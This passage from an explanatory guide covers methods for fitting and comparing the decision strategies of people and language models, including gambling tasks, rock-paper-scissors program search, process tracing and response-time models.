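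Some researchers see less value in recovery checks. *Transsaccadic working memory in healthy ageing and neurodegenerative disease* (2026) compares them to a power calculation, which helps in planning an experiment but has limited use once the data are in. It also points out that a complicated process can produce the same data as a simple one, in which case a good procedure will select the simple one and appear to fail the check. That view is reasonable if the goal is only to find the best description of the data, but a researcher who wants to know how the agent decides still needs to find out that the two processes are easy to confuse.

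### Compare strategy fingerprints

A *strategy fingerprint* is the set of fitted parameters and condition effects that describes how one agent decides. For the slot machine game, it could include the learning rate, choice consistency, habit and side bias, along with the change in choices after the odds swap.

Each entry needs a margin of error. The evaluator can estimate it by drawing games at random from the agent's record, with repeats allowed, until the new set is as large as the original. The evaluator then refits the strategy to the new set and repeats the whole process 1,000 times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the original estimate is.

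Suppose Ruth's learning rate is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.05, and a language model's is 0.45 with a standard error of 0.06. The standard error of the difference is √(0.05² + 0.06²), or about 0.08, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 0 to 0.30. The interval barely includes 0, so the two could have the same learning rate. If the claim is about people in general, the evaluator also needs to estimate learning rates for many people and check whether the language model's rate falls within their range.

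Different parameter values can give the same choices. Suppose both machines start at 0.5 and the learner wins once on A. The difference in value is then α/2, so the next choice depends only on α multiplied by β. A learner with α = 0.5 and β = 2.5 has a 65% chance of playing A again, and so does one with α = 0.25 and β = 5. Two-choice games could never separate these learners, however many were played. Longer games would, because after a long run of wins on A, the first learner's chance of playing A approaches 78% and the second's approaches 92%.

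Some parameter values are hard to estimate in any game of this kind. Once β is high enough that the agent almost always takes the better machine, doubling it hardly changes the agent's choices. If β is close to 0, the machines' estimated values hardly affect the choices, so the choices provide almost no information about α. Because a large difference in a parameter may make little difference to what the agents do, it helps to simulate both agents from their fitted parameters and compare their choices.

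Comparing parameters can mislead an evaluator if the strategy fits one agent badly. For example, an agent might play A, B, A, B and so on, whatever happens. The learning strategy cannot represent this pattern, so its best fit has a β close to 0, which normally means random choice. An evaluator who compared that β with Ruth's would conclude that the agent is very noisy, although its choices are completely predictable. Before comparing parameters, an evaluator should check that the strategy predicts and reproduces each agent's behavior reasonably well.

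### Gathering evidence and using it

Two agents can succeed equally often while making different mistakes. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a game that shows where the mistakes happen. One of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time, and the other three each light up red 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then says which one is the 90% button. Only the final answer earns points. Some buttons are randomly unavailable each round, which helps distinguish a player who follows the evidence from one who keeps pressing the same button.

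Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the one that favors red. If the player presses A and sees red, the chance for A rises to 37.5%. A second press then raises it to 52% if the result is red or lowers it to 11% if the result is green. In this game, the best policy is always to press the available button with the highest chance, then name the button with the highest chance at the end. This policy succeeds 67.8% of the time.

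Guiomar and colleagues split an agent's shortfall into two parts by keeping its presses but replacing its final answer with the best one. The gap between the resulting success rate and 67.8% is the sampling loss, which comes from gathering poor evidence. The gap between the resulting success rate and the agent's actual one is the inference loss, which comes from using the evidence poorly.

Forty-six people played 100 games each in a live competition and succeeded about 61% of the time. GPT-5 mini, the best model, succeeded about 63% of the time with extended reasoning. But people lost 1.5 percentage points through sampling and 5.8 through inference, while eight models with extended reasoning lost an average of 5.1 points through sampling and 2.9 through inference. Sampling loss was higher than in people for all 36 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The gap was small enough to be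 due to chance only for Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Extended reasoning reduced inference loss by 10.9 points on average but sampling loss by only 3.0. More thinking about the final answer doesn't explain the difference, because with extended reasoning gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, wrote 8,000 to 12,000 tokens (pieces of text) per sampling round and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer. Some of the models' sampling loss may come from trying to press unavailable buttons, which the human version of the game prevented. But even on valid presses, people followed the best policy more closely than models with extended reasoning did.

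Guiomar and colleagues then fitted a strategy that starts from the correct probabilities and allows several kinds of departure from them. Here are some of the fits, with the losses in percentage points:

| Agent | Sampling loss | Inference loss | Memory | Sampling gain | Final sharpness | Inertia | Weight on button A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0 | 0 | −0.004 | 3.76 | 10.51 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
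| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 0.081 | 1.74 | 1.71 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 mini, extended reasoning | 4.1 | 1.2 | −0.019 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 6.4 | 1.9 | −0.005 | 0.63 | 2.06 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 7.3 | 15.6 | −0.037 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 1.45 | 0.52 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 11.5 | 10.4 | −2.337 | 2.04 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

A memory value of 0 means that all the evidence counts equally. If the value is positive, evidence counts less as it gets older. At the human value of 0.081, evidence from ten rounds earlier keeps e^(−0.81), or 44%, of its weight. A negative value gives early evidence more weight than later evidence. For gpt-oss-20b at low effort, for example, the second round counts only 10% as much as the first.

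Sampling gain measures how strongly the agent's beliefs guide its presses, and final sharpness measures how strongly they guide its final answer. Inertia is the tendency to press the same button again. The last column shows the preference for pressing button A regardless of evidence, where 0.25 means no preference. People forget a little and don't always name the most likely button. The reasoning models remember almost perfectly, but their beliefs guide their presses much less than people's do.

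Apertus 8B, a small open model, had the sampling gain closest to people's (1.75, against 1.74) but the highest sampling loss of all, at 12.6 points. Its memory value is about −2.5, so the gain multiplies a belief based on little more than the first round. Comparing sampling gain alone would therefore make this model look the most humanlike.

The best policy has no favorite button, but its fitted weights for the final answer range from 0.22 to 0.29, which gives a rough idea of the error in these numbers. People's slight preferences are therefore close to noise, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's weight of 0.51 on pressing button A, even with extended reasoning, is probably a real bias. Centaur's weight on button A was 0.83, and its success rate was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

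For every agent, the fitted strategy predicted held-out games better than a baseline that used only how often the agent picked each button. Simulated games reproduced the agents' inference losses well (correlation 0.95) and their sampling losses less well (0.75). The fitting procedure also recovered known parameters, except for memory in agents that chose almost at random.

But the human fit pools all 46 people, whose individual success rates ranged from about 37% to 77%, so it may not describe any of them. The baseline was also a weak alternative. In one example, gpt-oss-20b reasoned that it should name the button with the highest share of reds. That rule ranks a button that was red on its only press above one that was red on 8 of 9 presses, although the evidence favors the second by 12 to 1. A fuller comparison would include this rule as a candidate.

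Guiomar and colleagues also looked for signs of the fitted strategy inside gpt-oss-20b. They recorded its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next, during 50 games at low effort and 50 at high effort. For each round, they averaged the activations over the last five tokens of the model's reasoning. They trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the model's choice from these averages. On held-out data, the probe explained more than 80% of the variation in choices at both effort levels. A probe trained at one effort level failed almost completely to predict choices at the other.

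In one game, the evidence favored button C until about round 11 and then favored A. At high effort, the activations moved away from the average pattern for C in round 12 and settled near the pattern for A from round 14. At low effort, they stayed near the pattern for C throughout, as the strongly negative memory value predicts.

This agreement is encouraging, but it comes from a single game. The last tokens of the reasoning often contain the answer, so the probe may partly be detecting what the model has just written. Guiomar and colleagues describe the link as a correlation. To show that these activations cause the choice, researchers would have to alter them and see whether the choice changes.

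### The Iowa Gambling Task

In the Iowa Gambling Task, the player repeatedly takes a card from one of four decks. Decks A and B pay more per card than C and D, but their penalties make them worse in the long run. C and D are equally good on average, but D's penalties are rarer and larger.

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a reworded version of the task to 120 people and ran it 120 times with each of five language models. All five models outperformed people. In the last ten of the 80 rounds, people chose C 32% of the time and D 29%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose C 9% of the time and D 88%, while o4-mini chose C 80% of the time and D 15%. Li and colleagues contrast the models' preferences with people's balanced choices, but people's average would also look balanced if some strongly preferred C and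 others D.

The fitted strategy keeps a value E for each deck. All four values fade each round, and the chosen deck then gains the utility u of its payoff x:

E ← A × E + u

For a gain, u is x^s, and for a loss it is −λ × |x|^s. Here s is sensitivity to the size of the payoff, and λ is the extra weight on losses. A softmax rule then turns the values into choices, with consistency set by c. The average estimates were:

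| | A | s | λ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 0.41 |
| o4-mini | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.49 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.87 | 0.52 |

In Li and colleagues' equation, A is the share of the old value that survives each round. Their fitted values imply that the models weight recent and past outcomes more evenly than people do. An outcome from ten rounds ago keeps 3% of its weight for people, 22% for GPT-4o and 80% for DeepSeek-R1. Li and colleagues call A the learning rate and write the opposite, that people weight outcomes more evenly. The task format may explain much of the difference between people and models, because each prompt listed all the earlier choices and results, while people had to remember them.

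The consistency values are misleading on their own. Gemini and people have the same c, but Gemini forgets more slowly, so its deck values grow much larger. If a deck adds 1 to its value on each of 20 choices in a row, its value reaches 3.4 for people and about 18 for Gemini. The odds of choosing that deck again over one with a value of 0 are then about 7 to 1 for people and more than 20,000 to 1 for Gemini.

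A second task in the same study is an even clearer case. Players guessed whether a coin was under a red or a blue box and bet part of their score on the guess. In the fitted strategy, the utility of losing a bet is ln(1 + ρ × S × (1 − b)), where S is the player's score, b is the share of it they bet and ρ is their risk aversion. Li and colleagues conclude that Gemini, with an average ρ of 692, was more risk-averse than people, whose median was 6.4.

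When ρ is large, however, raising it further adds nearly the same amount to the utility of every bet, so it hardly affects which bet the player prefers. With a score of 100, cutting the bet from 95% to 5% raises the utility of losing by 2.92 when ρ is 6.4 and by 2.94 when ρ is 692. The bets themselves are better evidence than the fitted ρ. People bet much more as the odds improved, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of their score whatever the odds. This condition effect belongs in the fingerprint, and it doesn't depend on any fitted strategy.

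The significance tests in this study also need caution, because Li and colleagues used a method that pulls each run's estimates toward its group's average. Among DeepSeek-R1's runs, the estimates of A have a standard deviation of only 0.001, compared with 0.126 among people. Tests that treat such estimates as independent measurements overstate the certainty of a difference. The researchers report that their estimation converged, meaning the calculation settled on an answer, but they report no check that the method recovers known parameters.

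### Timing in a cooperative card game

Choices about when to act can be fitted in the same way. In the card game The Mind, two players must play all their cards in ascending order without communicating, so the only clue to a partner's cards is how long the partner waits. Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026), in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, tested 150 people, three computer-use agents, which operate the game on a screen, and ten language models playing through text prompts. Their partners were computer programs with known strategies. The game has ten levels, and each player gets one card on the first and ten on the last.

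Suppose the last card was 20 and a player holds 40. A linear strategy waits in proportion to the gap, so at half a second per number it plays after 10 seconds. A Bayesian strategy treats the partner's silence as evidence. It assumes that a partner whose lowest card is k stays silent for t seconds with probability

e^(−(t / (0.5 × (k − 20)))²)

If the partner's lowest card is equally likely to be 30 or 60, 7 seconds of silence raises the chance that it is 60 to 86%, because the probability of that silence is 0.14 with a 30 and 0.88 with a 60. The Bayesian partners in the study played once they were 85% sure that they held the lower card, so here they would play about 3 seconds earlier than partners using the linear strategy.

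Yang and colleagues fitted six strategies to each game: random timing, a constant wait, linear timing, Bayesian timing, and versions of the last two that adjusted to the pace of play. When a player's partner played first, the player's full waiting time was unknown, so the likelihood used the probability that the player would still be waiting at that moment.

A Bayesian strategy most often had the best AIC for the larger language models, and for people when their partners were Bayesian or adjusted their pace. A constant wait fitted people best when their partners were random, or were linear and never adjusted. Smaller models mostly looked random. The best strategy by BIC was the same type as the best by AIC in 80.3% of games, and otherwise tended to be simpler.

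The experimental conditions still affected people and the larger models differently, which a strategy label alone would not show. Several models changed how long they waited when the prompt asked them for a decision every quarter of a second instead of every second. They seemed to respond to how many times they had been asked as well as to how much time had passed.

Yang and colleagues also argue that people adapt to their partners more consistently than GPT-6 does. With linear partners that adjusted their pace, people's error rate fell from 18.8% in the first third of their cards to 12.6% in the last third, while GPT-6's went from 9.5% to 9.4%. With the equivalent Bayesian partners, both error rates fell by similar proportions, from 14.6% to 10.7% for people and from 10.0% to 7.2% for GPT-6. GPT-6 also played only 10 games with each partner, compared with 30 for people. The evidence that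 GPT-6 fails to adapt is therefore much stronger for the linear partners than for the Bayesian ones.

The study reports no model recovery check, although each fit used at most 55 cards and the Bayesian strategies had the most parameters. A partial check would be easy to add because the researchers wrote the strategy of the partner in every game. Fitting the six strategies to the partners' timing would show how often the procedure misclassifies a linear player as Bayesian.

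## Search for strategies that no one has listed

Most candidate strategies come from research on people, so a list of them may not include one that describes a language model. For example, an agent might play slot machine A twice, then B twice, then A twice again, regardless of what the machines pay. None of the five strategies that Wilson and Collins compared can reproduce this pattern. Researchers who simulated choices from the best-scoring one would see that something was wrong, but not what was missing. They can now have a language model write new strategies as short computer programs, and keep the ones that predict the agent's choices well.

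### How the search works

*Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) adapts FunSearch, a tool that has a language model repeatedly edit programs and keeps the best ones. The paper uses data from three species learning from rewards. For each species, the resulting programs predicted choices better than the best models that researchers had written by hand.

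Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used a newer tool, AlphaEvolve, to compare people with language models at rock-paper-scissors. Their search works like this:

1. The researchers write a template program. After each round, it receives both players' moves, the reward and anything it has stored in memory. It returns a probability for each possible next move and an updated memory. The first version gives every move a probability of 1/3.
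2. A language model, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives a program along with some earlier programs and their scores, and proposes changes to the code.
3. Gradient descent fits up to ten parameters, such as learning rates. It keeps adjusting them in the direction that makes the recorded choices more probable, until further adjustment hardly helps.
4. The software scores the program on games that it did not use for fitting, and separately on how simple the code is.
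5. Good programs go back to the language model for more changes, and the cycle repeats.
6. At the end, the researchers take the simplest program whose score is within a small margin of the best.

The score in step 4 is the normalized likelihood, e^(−NLL), which is roughly the probability the program typically gives to the player's actual move. Higher is better, and guessing among three moves scores 0.333. Wang and colleagues set the margin at 0.005.

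They measured simplicity by Halstead effort, an estimate of how much work a programmer would need to understand the code. It depends on the number of operators (symbols such as + and =) and operands (names and numbers):

effort = (η₁ / 2) × (N₂ / η₂) × (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(η₁ + η₂)

Here η₁ and η₂ are the numbers of distinct operators and operands, and N₁ and N₂ are the totals including repeats. Ignoring brackets, the learning rule V = V + α × (r − V) has an effort of 84. The same rule written as V = (1 − α) × V + α × r has an effort of 99. The measure therefore depends on how the code is written, and two programs that always make the same predictions can get different scores.

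A search can also reach a good score for a bad reason. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, ran a similar search on a two-step planning task, with and without automatic checks that reject invalid programs and remove redundant parameters. When the search started from a standard learning model, its average BIC (lower is better) was 221 with the checks and 158 without them. The lower score may not be a real improvement, because scores without the checks varied widely between runs and 2.5% of the accepted programs used the choice they were supposed to predict. The template in step 1 guards against the second problem by making each prediction before the next move arrives.

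The results also depend on the program the search starts from. Kwon and colleagues got worse results in the planning task when they started from a nearly blank program, but better results in a learning task and a memory task. The search is therefore worth running from several starting points.

The evaluator can test the search, like a fixed list, on simulated agents that use a known strategy. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) report in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* that their system recovered such strategies, including unconventional ones. Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) report similar success in *AUTO-PSYCH* with a system that also runs its own experiments. Recovering unconventional strategies matters most here, because a search that could only rediscover textbook ideas would be little better than a list.

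### People and language models at rock-paper-scissors

Wang and colleagues took their human data from an earlier experiment, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices against 15 scripted opponents. Each game lasted 300 rounds, with 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Seven of the opponents followed a fixed rule 90% of the time. One of these played the move that would beat its own last move, so it cycled from rock to paper to scissors. The other eight looked for patterns in the player's moves and exploited them.

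The language models Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and gpt-oss-120b (an open model) played the same opponents. Each played 20 games against every opponent, or 90,000 choices in all. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may play differently.

People and models both won often against opponents that followed the simplest fixed rules and less often as the rules became more complex. None did much better than chance against the hardest opponents. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people overall and found the patterns sooner, but people's win rates ended up similar. The win rate of gpt-oss-120b fell as the game went on.

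The simplest good programs had two main parts, a value table and an opponent record. The value table stored how well each move had been rewarded, and most programs kept separate values for each combination of the two players' previous moves. The opponent record stored what the opponent tended to do.

| Program for | Opponent record | Entries in value table | Learns from moves it didn't play |
|---|---|---|---|
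| People | How often the opponent plays each move (3 numbers) | 27 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | How often each move follows each other move (9) | 27 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same (9) | 27 | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | How often each move follows each pair of moves (27) | 27 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | How often the opponent plays each move (3) | 3 | Yes |

The larger records help against the opponent that cycles. Over a long game it plays each move a third of the time, so counting its moves doesn't help predict the next one. A record of which move follows which shows that paper comes after rock nine times in ten, so the best move after it plays rock is scissors. Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger models win more than people do because they keep more complex models of their opponents.

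### Test each program on the other agents

Wang and colleagues also tested each agent's program on every other agent's choices. They refitted the parameters each time, so the resulting table compares the structure of the programs and not their settings. Here is an invented example with two agents:

| Choices to predict | Program found for people | Program found for Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| People's | 0.42 | 0.40 |
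| Gemini's | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because some agents are easier to predict than others. In this example, even the program found for people predicts Gemini better than it predicts people. Within each row, the program found for that agent predicts it best, which suggests that the agents differ. If the two programs had predicted people's choices equally well, the Gemini program might have been more general, and able to imitate people with the right parameters.

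In the real table, the program for people predicted every language model significantly worse than that model's own program did. The models' programs likewise predicted people worse than the program for people did. These results are better evidence of a difference than the programs' code, because they don't depend on how anyone interprets the code.

The program for each of the three stronger models predicted the other two models' choices well. The gap from the best program was 0 on Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices, 0.005 on Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 0.017 on GPT-5.1's. Wang and colleagues infer from this that the three models behave similarly, but the gap on GPT-5.1's choices is more than three times the margin within which they treated programs as equally good.

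### Is the opponent record the reason?

Wang and colleagues call the programs hypotheses that may not match the real causes of behavior. This caution is especially important for the claim that people only count moves. People won well above a third of their rounds against the simpler opponents, including the one that cycles, and counting moves alone can't achieve that. In the human program, the value table must account for these wins. It uses the player's own last move and a count of the opponent's moves that gives recent ones more weight. If the fitted learning rate is high enough, this count is little more than the opponent's last move, and the program can learn to play scissors after the opponent plays rock.

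So the human program can exploit some of the same patterns as Gemini's, but more slowly, because it has to try each reply to learn how well it works. All four programs for language models also learn from the moves they didn't play, which could speed up learning however large the opponent record is. This can't be the whole explanation, because gpt-oss-120b's program also learns this way, and that model played worse than people.

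The models and people also played under different conditions. As in the Iowa Gambling Task, the models could read every earlier round, while people had to remember them. People's simpler record may therefore reflect limited memory rather than a simpler way of thinking about opponents. The prompt also told the models to consider the opponent's strategy.

Several programs often fit the same behavior equally well. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) searched for programs that reproduce individual wrong answers to visual puzzles. They found programs for about half of people's wrong answers, with a median of two different programs per distinct answer. For rock-paper-scissors, Wang and colleagues checked the programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro that no other program beat on both fit and simplicity. Most of those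 that fitted well modeled the opponent in some way. But the researchers didn't check the size of the opponent record, and the conclusion depends on it. Think-aloud reports could help choose between programs that fit equally well.

The margin of 0.005 is also looser than it looks. The program chosen for Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.491. The rule would treat a program that scored 0.496 as tied with it, even though that program would make a typical 300-round game about 21 times as probable (0.496 / 0.491, raised to the power of 300). The simplest program may therefore leave out a real part of how the model decides.

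A different measure of simplicity could also select different programs. Halstead effort hardly penalizes memory, because replacing a list of 3 numbers with a 3 × 3 table adds only a symbol or two to the code. The "simple" program selected for people updates 33 stored numbers as it plays, which no one does in their head. The wording of the search prompt may also have had an effect. The published version specifies models of human behavior, which could steer the search toward familiar psychology when the data come from a language model.

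Finally, most people played only one game, so the human program has a single set of parameters for everyone and may not describe any one person well. This matters less for a language model, whose games all come from the same system. To check whether the single program hides differences between people, a researcher could fit two or three programs to the human data, use the first 150 rounds of each game to choose which one applies, and see whether this improves predictions for the remaining rounds.

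The most useful follow-up needs no new data. Researchers could add Gemini's 3 × 3 record to the human program, remove it from Gemini's, refit both and let them play the scripted opponents. Wang and colleagues showed that their programs reproduce each agent's win rates, but they fed in the recorded history at every round, so the programs never played from their own earlier choices. If Gemini's program still learns quickly without the larger record, the record is not the reason for its advantage. A new experiment could then show people the full list of earlier rounds, or show the models only the last few. If the gap between people and models closes, memory explains most of it.

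*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such checks can change the interpretation. The team, which overlaps with Wang's, first searched for the best fit and then simplified the programs to three levels, so readers can see what each level loses. In a game with four options, the programs for people seemed to learn the value of the chosen option gradually. When the researchers removed parts of the code, they found that a program could simply replace the old value with the latest reward.

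The values of the unchosen options, however, drifted toward the average of recent rewards. Together these rules predict that a high reward on the last trial makes people repeat their choice, while high rewards on earlier trials make them switch. Standard learning models predict that earlier rewards also encourage repetition. Kasenberg and colleagues checked the human data and found the pattern that the new rules predict. A stricter test uses new participants. Jagadish and colleagues ran one in a preregistered study, which confirmed the distinctive predictions of a theory their system had found.

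### Use a strong predictor to find what is missing

To improve a strategy, a researcher needs to know where its predictions go wrong. The largest misses are an unreliable guide because many of them are noise. Suppose 60% of people would choose an option and the strategy predicts 55%. In a sample of 20 people, the observed share has a standard error of 11 percentage points, which is too large to reliably detect a 5-point miss.

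Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, propose comparing the theory with a strong predictor trained on a large dataset. If f is the true pattern, g the theory's prediction and y the observed data, then on average

(y − g)² = (f − g)² + σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Replacing y with the strong predictor's output helps when the predictor's own errors add less than σ² does. The method is called scientific regret minimization because it concentrates on errors that the theory could have avoided.

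Agrawal and colleagues tried it on the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. In the dilemma with the largest prediction error, over 99% of 649 people had apparently chosen to kill four humans and spare a dog and three cats. The simple theory and a neural network both predicted the opposite, so the researchers suspected the data rather than the theory. They looked instead at where the theory disagreed with the network and found three effects, which they confirmed in new experiments. One concerned the age at which people hold someone responsible.

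Binz and colleagues used Centaur as the strong predictor, so they didn't need to collect a large dataset for the task. In their example, people chose between two products that four experts had each approved or rejected. Some experts were more reliable than others. The researchers used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a candidate strategy, in which people pick the product with more approvals and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This strategy had an AIC of 181.7, much worse than Centaur's 72.5 (lower is better).

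In the choices that Centaur predicted well and the strategy missed, people had picked the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert favored it. Suppose the best expert approves only product A, and the two least reliable experts approve only B. Counting approvals gives A 1 point and B 2. Weighting the experts 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 gives A 1 point and B 0.375. Binz and colleagues replaced the either-or rule with a weighted average of the two scores. With 70% of the weight on the second score, A wins by 1 to 0.86. The new strategy had an AIC of 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's, and it is still easy to understand. But they scored it on the same choices they had used to come up with the change, so it needs a test on new ones.

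Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) later automated the revision in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*. They gave a language model the strategy's code and the choices that only Centaur had predicted well, and asked it for a better version. After five rounds, the average AIC was 80.7, and the best program reached 71.7. Many of the programs gave extra weight to the most reliable expert.

An evaluator studying a language model may not need a predictor, because they can measure the model's choice probability to within about 3 percentage points by giving it the same history in 1,000 fresh conversations. The evaluator can do this for a few hundred histories, find the ones where the program is furthest from the measured probability, and give them to the language model that proposes the next changes.

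## Record how the choice was reached

Ruth and her sister buy the same product in every possible store, so no program fitted to their purchases can tell them apart. An evaluator who wants to know which of them is shopping needs process data. Process data also help when two strategies sometimes lead to different choices, because those cases may be rare. In an experiment in *Neural Signatures of Rational and Heuristic Choice Strategies*, a rule that weighs all the evidence predicted 80% of people's choices, and a rule that stops at the first decisive piece of evidence predicted 71.4%. The two rules made different predictions on only 39% of trials.

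### Information search

Psychologists have long used a program called Mouselab to record what people look at. It shows the options as a table, with each value hidden in a box. The person opens the boxes with the mouse, and the program records which ones they open, in what order and for how long.

Suppose Ruth's store hides the price and quality of two products. Ruth opens both prices and then both qualities. Her sister opens the price and quality of one product, then those of the other. Researchers often summarize the order with the Payne index, which *The Relationship Between Cognitive Abilities and the Decision-Making Process* defines as

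(option moves − attribute moves) / (option moves + attribute moves)

An option move stays with one product and goes to another attribute, and an attribute move stays with one attribute and goes to the other product. Moves that change both don't count. The four strategies below would leave these records:

| Strategy | Order of search | Boxes opened | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each product (Ruth's sister) | One product, then the other | 4 | +1 |
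| Weigh the differences (Ruth) | Prices, then qualities | 4 | −1 |
| Stop at the first attribute that differs | Prices, then qualities only if the prices are equal | 2 or 4 | −1 |
| Buy the first product listed (Tom) | None | 0 | None |

The index separates the sisters, but it gives Ruth the same score as a shopper who cares only about price unless prices are equal. To tell Ruth from that shopper, the evaluator has to check whether each of them looks at the qualities after seeing that the prices differ.

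Real search records are messier. Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013), in *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, derived numerical predictions for two ways of choosing between gambles. One weighs every payoff by its probability. The other, the priority heuristic, first compares the two minimum payoffs and stops if they differ by at least a tenth of the largest payoff. Otherwise it compares the probabilities of the minimums, and then the maximum payoffs. If one gamble pays $100 or $20 and the other pays $60 or $40, the minimums differ by $20, which is more than a tenth of $100, so the heuristic chooses the second gamble without comparing anything else.

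Each of the two gambles has two payoffs and two probabilities, so there are eight boxes to open. Pachur and colleagues assumed that everyone first opens each box once. A person who then applies the heuristic to these gambles reopens the two minimums, so 6 of the 10 look-ups are at payoffs. A person who weighs everything should look at payoffs and probabilities equally often. In problems of this kind, 57.1% of people's look-ups were at payoffs, close to the 60% the heuristic predicts. But overall, the look-up frequencies fitted neither account and depended mainly on how similar the two gambles were. The heuristic did better at predicting the order of search. In a second experiment, people seemed to rely on it more in difficult problems and to make more trade-offs in easy ones.

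Pachur and colleagues conclude that how often people look at something is at best weakly related to the weight they give it. A shopper may check two prices repeatedly because they are close, even if price matters little to her. An evaluator should therefore be wary of inferring how much something matters to an agent from how often the agent looks at it.

Opening the boxes also takes effort, which may change how people process the information, according to *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, which recommends eye tracking. The review *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making* reports that Mouselab studies suggested people first compare products on single attributes and then examine one product at a time, but eye movements show them switching back and forth between the two strategies.

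A language model that receives the whole table in its prompt leaves no search record. The closest substitute is to make the model request each value. The order of its first requests and its stopping point are then fairly comparable with a person's. The number of repeat look-ups is not comparable, because an opened value stays in the model's context, while a person may forget it. Stopping is also hard to interpret when information is free. In the experiment with the 39% of informative trials, people could see six pieces of evidence for free. They opened 4.7 on average, and the number did not vary with the rule their choices favored. A small charge for each box, the same for people and model, would give both a reason to stop.

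Time pressure also limits search. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, found by simulation that several shortcuts do better than weighing all the information when time is short, because a shortcut is further along when time runs out. They also found that people adapted their search to the time available. A person's search record therefore depends on the conditions in which it was made, so a model with unlimited requests is a poor match for a person in a hurry.

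### People and agents with the same search tool

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compared people and AI agents that used the same keyword search engine to answer 500 questions about a collection of 800 PDF documents. The interface logged every query and page view. The best agent, built on Gemini 3 Pro, was exactly as accurate as people:

| | People | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
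| Final accuracy | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Accuracy when limited to one step | About 50% | About 12% |
| Kuiper statistic | 14.6 | 25.8 |

People and Gemini often succeeded on different questions. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.24, compared with about 0.43 for pairs of models with similar accuracy. Of the 107 questions that only one of them got right, people answered 54 and Gemini 53. When people failed on these questions, they had usually found the right page but misread it, whereas Gemini failed to find the right document about as often as it misread the page.

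The Kuiper statistic measures how accuracy changes with effort. With the questions sorted from least to most effort, a running total adds 1 for each correct answer and subtracts the average accuracy for every question. The statistic is the gap between the total's highest and lowest values. If an agent gets two easy questions right and then spends more effort on two that it gets wrong, the total rises to 1 and falls back to 0, so the statistic is 1. If right and wrong answers alternate, it is 0.5. With 500 questions and 82% accuracy, the statistic would average about 11 even if effort and success were unrelated. People's 14.6 is not far above that, while Gemini put much of its extra effort into questions it then got wrong.

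The first-step result looks like the clearest sign of a different process, and the study attributes it to people's better planning. But as the study warns, a step can include different amounts of work. A person may read several pages after one query, while an agent that has found the answer may run another search to check it, and under a one-step limit that extra search would count as a failure. Page views and timestamps could settle this by showing whether the right page was already open after the first query.

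The content of the queries is easier to compare. The study measured the distance in meaning between each query and the one before it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the best agents, changed its queries the most, with an average distance of 0.38. GPT-4.1 Nano, the weakest, barely changed them, with an average of 0.10. All these models date from 2025, so the numbers may not hold for newer ones.

### Response time

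Response times can separate agents whose choices are identical. In a common family of models, a person deciding between two options accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. Suppose the evidence starts at 0 and drifts toward the better option at rate v, with random noise of variance 1 per second, and the person chooses when it reaches a or −a. Then

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2va))

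mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(va)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The choices depend only on v multiplied by a, so they can't distinguish a quick shopper from a careful one who extracts less from each glance:

| | v | a | Better option chosen | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick shopper | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.8 s |
| Careful shopper | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.0 s |
| Quick shopper, harder choice | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.9 s |
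| Careful shopper, harder choice | 0.25 | 2 | 73% | 3.7 s |

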